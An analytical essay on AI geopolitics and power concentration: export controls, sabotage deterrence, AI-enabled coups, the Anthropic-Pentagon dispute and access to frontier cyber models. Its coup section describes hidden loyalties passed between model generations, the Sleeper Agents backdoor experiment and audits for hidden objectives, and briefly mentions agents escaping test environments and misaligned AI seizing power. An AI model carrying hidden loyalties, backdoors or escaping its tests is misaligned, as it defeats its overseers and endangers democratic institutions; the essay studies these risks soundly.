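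The measured size of a lead also depends on the test. Cybersecurity is only one skill, and a company may be further behind in it than in others. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) found that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi on another general index when Kimi launched in October. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so by that index Kimi was less than two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make a trailing model look better than it is.

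Some open-weight models also come from American companies. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December. Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed, so the gap between the two countries could be smaller than these figures suggest. It could also be larger because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything.

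Unlike the other figures, Anthropic's forecast assumes a change of policy. Such a long lead might come from compute. According to Epoch's figures, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, and new capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. By a rough calculation, if both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would need a little over two years to reach the present American total, though Chinese models are much less than two years behind American ones.

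Anthropic thinks smuggling, rented chips and distillation mostly explain why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips. If so, closing those routes could let the gap in models grow toward the gap in chips. But a follower also needs fewer resources than a leader because it knows what works, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Better enforcement wouldn't change either, so tighter controls might add much less than a year to the lead.

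### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI development comes from China. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives have some reason to exaggerate, because a chip shortage excuses slow progress and supports their case for imports. Still, China has only a tenth of the world's AI compute, and it would surely build more and larger models if it could buy chips freely.

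A short gap in models doesn't show that the controls have failed. The gap might have been even shorter without them, and nobody can observe what it would have been.

Critics worry that the controls will speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei's engineers money, feedback and practice. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Chinese chip factories still struggle. The early spending shows that China would have tried to build its own chips anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard or that its chipmakers would have had as many customers. The factories' struggles are the stronger argument for now, given the Huawei figures.

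Both sides could be right over different periods. Chip factories take years to build, so controls might weaken China until 2030 and strengthen it afterwards. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will accept that trade-off, while someone who expects it in 2040 may not. If AI becomes good at designing chips and factories, the controls could start to strengthen China sooner.

The controls could also make China more hostile. In the 2013 race model, greater enmity can cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead. The controls could also put Taiwan at greater risk, because a China that can't buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if a war destroys the factories, though it would still lose a great deal. It's hard to say how much the controls have added to Beijing's hostility, since Washington and Beijing have plenty of other quarrels. The easing of the controls in January 2026 suggests that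 both sides can still bargain over chips.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals smuggle chips and build factories in response to a commercial disadvantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government that feared it was about to lose everything would sabotage the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied AI companies with training data.

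If a country close to building superintelligence loses control of the system, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it either way, and if it expects them to, it has reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, launch a larger cyberattack or, at worst, bomb a data centre.

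The threat works only if the rival can detect the project. Spies and satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't see from outside what its models can do. Even AI companies have trouble with this. OpenAI missed signs that its own agents were escaping their test environments. If the decisive step is a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre, a rival might learn of it too late. A rival that overestimates the leader, as the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force, might attack a project that was no threat.

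The leader also has to believe that its rival would act. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China means attacking a nuclear power, which might retaliate. The threat of secret cyberattacks is more believable because they're less likely to start a war, but a company can repair the damage and fix the weakness that let the attackers in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. Such resistance seems a real possibility, since AI is getting better at finding and fixing security flaws.

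Finally, both sides need to know what would provoke an attack. The use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models gradually, and most of the steps also have commercial uses. One possible red line is letting AI take over the work of building its successors. But by late 2026 American companies had already handed over some of this work, Chinese companies were trying to do the same, and neither government had publicly treated it as a reason to attack.

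Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call MAIM only "potentially stable", and they list spying on rival projects and defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside. Those measures would help, though bombing a remote data centre would also be easier to justify because it would endanger fewer civilians. And a country guarding its secrets to keep its lead won't readily open its data centres to a rival.

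Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that threats of sabotage could lead to war, and that sabotage would probably slow AI down but not stop it permanently. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. They still consider deterrence promising because it slows both sides down, while racing speeds them up. They think deterrence would matter most if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was close. A delay might then be enough if people used it for safety research or negotiations.

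The history that *Superintelligence Strategy* cites is less encouraging for the theory. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, although it was much stronger than either country at the time, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders may therefore hesitate even when they have the means to attack and a clear target. But the first Soviet and Chinese bombs didn't threaten to give their owners power over everyone else. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to do so might hesitate less.

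### Whether a decisive lead would invite an attack

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That may be true once the United States has it, but the period before then is difficult because a rival can see the advantage coming and can still act against it.

Suppose the rival estimates the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it against the rival (*p*), the chance that sabotage would prevent this (*q*), and the harm it would suffer otherwise (*L*). If it cares only about these things and the cost of the conflict, *C*, it should attack when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented values of 100 for *L* and 15 for *C*:

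| Stage of the leader's project | *p* | *q* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | No |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | Yes |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | No |

The rival is most dangerous in the middle stage, when it takes the threat seriously and still has a chance of stopping the project. Before then it doubts that the project will succeed, and afterwards it doubts that it can still stop the project. If the cost of conflict is above 25, the rival would not attack at any stage, and a nuclear-armed leader can make that cost very high. A large lead therefore wouldn't necessarily cause a war, but pursuing a decisive lead could create a period in which war looked sensible to the losing side.

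Whether a rival attacks to stop a lead depends largely on how long it expects the lead to last. If both sides expect ordinary commercial competition in AI to continue, a one-year lead gives little reason to attack. The same lead could give Beijing a much stronger reason if it thought AI would soon improve itself fast enough to make the gap permanent. Chinese leaders don't seem to think about AI mainly in those terms at present, which lowers the risk of a preventive attack. But American officials who keep describing AI as a race with one final winner are giving them a reason to change their minds.

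The leader could lower *p* by convincing its rival that it won't use its advantage to dominate. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China would come only once an American victory was clear, after the middle stage. To prevent an attack, an offer would have to come earlier, while the United States was still unsure of winning and China could still check whether the Americans were keeping their word.

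## How exclusive access could concentrate power inside a democracy

An American lead in AI would be held by particular companies or agencies, and if one of them had far better AI than anyone else, the easiest country for it to dominate would be its own. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want would do so even when they want something illegitimate.

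### Why rulers need cooperation

Human enforcers, officials and workers can refuse to help with a coup in a democracy, just as enforcers can refuse a dictator's orders. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin, drove out the elected German government and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge. Workers across the country went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within days. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

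People often obey orders they could refuse. When a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army found other officers who would. The possibility of refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but it still discourages coups, because a plotter can't be sure who will refuse, and anyone who hears about the plan might report it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the check. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

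*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three forms a takeover could take. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

### Three routes to a coup

AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Human officials have consciences and careers, and many have sworn an oath to the constitution. If a president replaced them with AI that put presidential orders above the law, no official would be left in those jobs to refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces. They expect commanders to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition with other countries could lead to rushed adoption. Loyal AI in the civil service would also be dangerous, because it could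 monitor opponents and produce propaganda even without robots. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

AI systems could appear to obey the law while secretly serving one person. A chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model without any other human knowing. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a later model was running military or government systems.

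In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a simple version of such hidden behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty that lasted through several generations of models and guided complicated plans would be much harder to build, but the experiment shows that standard safety training can't be relied on to remove a hidden trigger.

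The remaining route is for a few people to keep the best AI for themselves. Companies already have stronger models than the ones they release, and the gap could grow if those models speed up research. Executives or officials could then restrict access for security reasons, which might be valid. Those with access would have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts on strategy, persuasion and hacking. They might design weapons without engineers who could raise the alarm, or hack into military systems and take them over. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

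The danger of these routes depends on whether AI replaces people or only advises them. A plotter with a brilliant AI adviser still needs people willing to make arrests. The danger becomes much greater once machines can make the arrests, which requires robots and weapons as well as capable software.

The plotters might also lose control of the AI they used. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily bring in other people to watch it.

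### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in a democracy has automated most of its AI research, and its newest model is a year ahead of its rivals' models. The government asks the company to keep the model secret from foreign spies.

1. The company gives access to only 12 people, including three of the president's advisers. Its board could demand a record of every request, and employees could warn the legislature, but only if they know the model exists.
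2. The president cuts the civil service and has the model do much of its work. This saves money, and voters like it. The model takes its instructions from the president's office. The legislature could refuse the funding or make each agency control its own systems.
3. The advisers have the model search tax returns, building permits and campaign accounts for offences by opposition politicians and their donors. It finds thousands, many of them real. Prosecutors charge only the president's opponents. Judges could dismiss the charges as selective, but the defendants would first have to show that the president's friends had committed the same offences, and the government has the data.
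4. Courts strike down some of the president's orders. Within hours, the model writes new ones that are different enough to need another lawsuit. A higher court could issue a broader ruling, but it needs officials to enforce it, and the model has replaced many of them.
5. Before the next election, the government challenges the registrations of opposition voters and sends each citizen different propaganda. Local election officials could refuse to cooperate, especially in a country like the United States, where the states run elections.
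6. The president loses anyway and won't leave. Human soldiers and police could refuse to help. Machines that obey only the president could not.

The early steps are the easiest to stop, but each has a respectable justification and shows little evidence of bad intent. By the time the intent is obvious, the people who could have acted on it may have lost their jobs. Elected leaders in several countries have weakened courts and the press without help from AI. With it, they could do so faster and with fewer accomplices.

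### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A rule that AI must refuse to help with a coup would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But people often disagree about whether an order is legal until a court decides, and a commander can't wait months for an answer during a war. Anyone who controls the training can also remove the refusals, and a single change to a model could affect every copy, whereas a plotter has to win over human soldiers one by one.

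Audits have had some success. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. So an auditor may need access that a chief executive with something to hide would try to refuse. Auditing would also be harder if the AI hiding the loyalty were more capable than the auditors.

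Buying from several suppliers prevents one compromised model from controlling every system, but it doesn't help if all the models do whatever the president says. Closer supervision has a similar weakness, because officials are among the people who might stage a coup. It would be safer if inspectors also reported to the legislature and the courts. Sharing the best models would help other institutions notice a plot and respond to it, though it could also put dangerous abilities in more hands.

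### Dividing power

Davidson and colleagues mostly ask how to stop particular people from seizing power. In *Bounding Power* (2024), Deudney and Singh apply a more general constitutional argument to AI. Nobody can be sure that rulers will be good, so a free country gives different institutions the means to restrain each other. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". In an earlier book with the same main title, Deudney argued that free governments must avoid two dangers, a ruler whom nobody can restrain and disorder in which anyone can attack anyone else.

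AI could weaken this arrangement without any change to the constitution. Congress, the courts and the executive can check each other because different people work in them. If all three relied on the same AI, a hidden loyalty in it could affect all three at once. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to all three branches of the US government. The agreement wasn't sinister, but it shows how all three could come to rely on one supplier's AI.

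Private companies can also acquire powers that resemble a government's. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few firms are writing the rules of a new constitutional order, and that the people living under them have "no exit and no voice". That's an exaggeration where people can switch to another company's model, but it would be closer to the truth if one company had a long lead. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some advanced AI systems themselves as centres of power.

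In *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues against the usual goal of alignment, which is AGI that always tries to do what its operators want. He thinks such AGI would be catastrophically dangerous, mainly because it would give its operators so much power. Even if the first operators were decent, he thinks someone would almost certainly abuse this power eventually. Friederich suggests that if liberal democracies allow AGI at all, they should develop it as a project of the whole society over several generations. The resulting AGI would live in a kind of symbiosis with people and wouldn't simply obey whoever ran it.

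Friederich puts so much weight on time because small yearly risks add up. In a made-up example, a 1 percent chance of catastrophic abuse each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance over a century is only about 10 percent. His conclusion therefore depends on how much institutions could reduce the risk. His alternative also carries a risk that adds up over time, because AI that doesn't simply obey its operators could be harder for anyone to correct if its values turned out badly.

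Dividing power can also go too far. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AGI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state enough surveillance and control to become despotic, or by making companies and other private groups so capable that the state could no longer govern them.

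Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers in individual officials' decisions, in the structure of agencies, and in elections and other ways for citizens to influence government. For example, a welfare office might use AI to decide claims faster and more consistently, but its officials might then be unable to explain or overrule the decisions. If the office refused to use AI while private companies grew more competent, people might stop taking the state seriously. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that can change as AI does.

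Their argument complicates the case for sharing powerful AI widely. When many people have AGI, a president has more trouble dominating society, but a court also has more trouble enforcing a judgment against any one of them.

### One national project or several companies

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project-like AGI programme. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies the government's highest priority rating for industrial orders. These measures concerned money and speed, and didn't settle who would decide how to use the AGI.

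The original Manhattan Project isn't an encouraging precedent for public control. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares a single project, which would probably need substantial government involvement, with several competing ones. A single project's clearest advantage is in preventing theft, because spies have fewer targets. If five companies each had a 10 percent chance of losing the weights of a frontier model, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project with the same security. But rivals would probably try much harder to break into the single project, since it would be the best target and the most alarming.

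A single project would also end the race among Western companies. That race can leave the leading company little room for caution, even if China is far behind. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If centralising made the United States faster, it could widen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race, or it could lead China to speed up too. But bureaucracy could instead slow the project down.

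Several projects seem to provide better checks and balances than one. If one company's leaders misused their best model, another company with a similar model could notice and help others resist. Customers and employees could also move to another company. People who saw wrongdoing inside a single secret project might have nobody outside with the knowledge or the AI to help them.

However, several companies check each other only if they have similar capabilities and don't all depend on the same officials. If one company got a year ahead of the others, it would have much the same monopoly as a national project, but the legislature wouldn't control its budget.

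Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and concludes that it's "very unclear" whether one project would be better. It tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, and it thinks people should work on making either arrangement safer. Hadshar and Davidson wrote both this analysis and, with Finnveden, the coup report, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for the same worry.

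A compromise would be to centralise only pretraining. One closely monitored project would train the basic models and could do nothing else, while private companies competed to turn them into products. The project couldn't sell AI services at monopoly prices or use the profits for lobbying, and no Western company could race another to pretrain the largest model. But the project would still have the strongest models before anyone else, so the plan depends on whether outsiders could stop its managers from using them.

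### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed who sets the limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

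On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which contradicted the idea that Anthropic was too dangerous to use.

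Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

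Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He told the Department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions without human supervision. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things existing law was "not written to address". It offered to help the Department move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call and ask permission in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's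 president, Nicolás Maduro. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Department he did not object to it.

Hegseth had a good point about elections, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance if the law doesn't yet account for AI, and the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

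Amodei had made a similar point a month before the ultimatum. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named AI companies as a risk, though he found this awkward to say as the head of one. They control data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them, and some have daily contact with millions of people whom they could manipulate. He wanted the public to watch companies closely. By his own reasoning, Anthropic's two limits can't be the main protection against mass surveillance, because its management could drop them at any time.

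Anthropic also had less power over the Pentagon than the argument suggested. Its limits existed only in the contract. It couldn't see how the Department used Claude, and it couldn't alter a deployed model or shut it down. Michael at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. In court, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

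Two courts have reached different results because the Department acted under two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no good reason to think Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a proper hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. She said the Department was free to choose another supplier.

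The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. The majority read a 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the Department needs. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They reasoned that even without a remote switch, Anthropic would shape Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Department couldn't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered intentional subversion and that Congress hadn't meant it for a supplier that openly enforced its contract.

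For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, according to Huamani. The California ruling still forbids the wider ban. In September, the Department was already preparing to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

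On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

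If the appeals ruling stands, it could weaken a safeguard against coups that Davidson and colleagues want, which is for AI to refuse illegitimate orders even when it works for the government. The appeals court didn't rule on such refusals, but if a supplier's motive doesn't matter, an administration could argue that training a military model to refuse these orders is a supply chain risk.

The dispute also shows a limit to relying on several companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI's deal supported his claim. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists. They acted in their personal capacities, and ordering them to stay silent would have been harder for either company than retraining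 a model.

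## Who should be able to use the most capable systems

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what one customer could do with a model. Somebody also has to decide who gets to use the model at all. A developer can keep a new model for its own staff, publish the weights, or choose something in between:

| Who can use it | Who gains power | Who is exposed to misuse | Can the decision be reversed? |
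|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Its executives and researchers | Everyone else, if insiders abuse the model or thieves copy it | Yes |
| Selected partners | The partners, and the developer that picks them | Mainly organisations without access | Mostly, though partners keep what they have learned |
| The government first | The executive branch, especially its security agencies | Its opponents at home and abroad | In principle, but a company may struggle to cut off its own government |
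| Paying customers | Businesses and individuals who can afford it | Victims of customers who get around the safeguards | Yes, within hours |
| Anyone (open weights) | Everyone with enough compute | Everyone | No |

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, users send requests to a model running on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, people can download them and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't do any of this.

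A company can also offer the same model at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for the public and has safeguards that limit what it will do in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists Anthropic has vetted.

A developer that starts with narrow access can widen it later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, which is a good reason to be careful about publishing them. However, anyone who can withdraw access has power over the people who depend on it.

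### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners and said it had no plans for a general release. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

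Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its launch partners were 11 American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

The best-documented benefit is in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Even at 30 a month, the total for 2025 would be 360, which supports Anthropic's claim that Firefox fixed more bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

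Mythos Preview found 271 of those bugs for one release and roughly 37 more for others, nearly three-quarters of the total. The remaining 115 or so would still be about four times the number for a busy month in 2025. Mozilla also credits the software it wrote to direct the models and check their findings. It began that work with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, which had already found many unknown flaws. Mythos Preview clearly helped, but an organisation without it could have made some of this progress.

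Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over a computer. More than 100 people contributed code to fix the bugs. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking and fixing them as the new bottleneck. A volunteer project with two programmers might be unable to keep up, and its list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

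### Who chose, and who was left out

Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government had a say. The White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that one concern was computing capacity, because officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The existing users included the National Security Agency, which would have faced more competition for the same chips.

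On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions that included the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion, but no outside body checked how Anthropic applied it. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be best placed to run such work.

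People without access still benefited, because anyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes. But they couldn't use the model to search their own software, such as the programs a power company writes to run its grid, and their governments couldn't judge the danger for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, in three of ten attempts. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that authorities in the European Union had almost no insight into the model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to a successor, Mythos 5, only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

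### The cut-off of June 2026

On Friday, 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everybody.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave the government's reasons. Another company had claimed it could get around the safeguards on Mythos, and Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. This was a government-first policy, though Anthropic had already released the models.

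Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had a strong reason to minimise the problem because it was losing sales, but the government hadn't published evidence that would let anyone else judge. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

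The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

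The cut-off showed that hosted access can be withdrawn, which is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous. But British hospitals and researchers lost Fable 5 overnight because of a decision Britain had no vote in. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign buyers might conclude they shouldn't build their future on American AI.

### Open weights and the House report

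Nobody can switch off an open-weight model remotely, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In November 2026, Republican committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published a report on American companies' use of these models (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). The committees fear that the models will spread as cheap Huawei telecoms equipment did. That equipment spread through American networks despite a warning from Congress in 2012, and removing it required a $5 billion programme. The committees fear that AI models will be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

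The report examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on infrastructure in the United States, and Airbnb hasn't paid a Chinese developer for them. Companies gave the committees much the same reasons for using such models: they're cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

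The chairs worry most about hacking. An American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, also called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The House Homeland Security Committee says someone could strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks.

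If the September comparison is right, Glasswing's partners had about five months before anyone could download a comparable model for this purpose. That is a little sooner than Anthropic predicted in June, when it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report with 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the AI components in products, and building American open-weight models. A ban could protect a power station from hidden behaviour in a Chinese model, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the model to attack the power station. To prevent those attacks, defenders have to fix the flaws that criminals would exploit, or governments have to persuade Chinese companies not to publish the weights.

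The comparison with Huawei is also weaker in that Alibaba can't turn off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has, or raise its price. Later versions could become expensive or unavailable, and the House Homeland Security Committee says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But Airbnb could keep using the old version while it looked for another supplier.

The main argument for open models is that a company, university or small country that has the weights doesn't depend on the goodwill of a few American executives or the US government. It can study the model, adapt it to its own language and keep its data at home. The June cut-off didn't affect anyone running an open-weight model.

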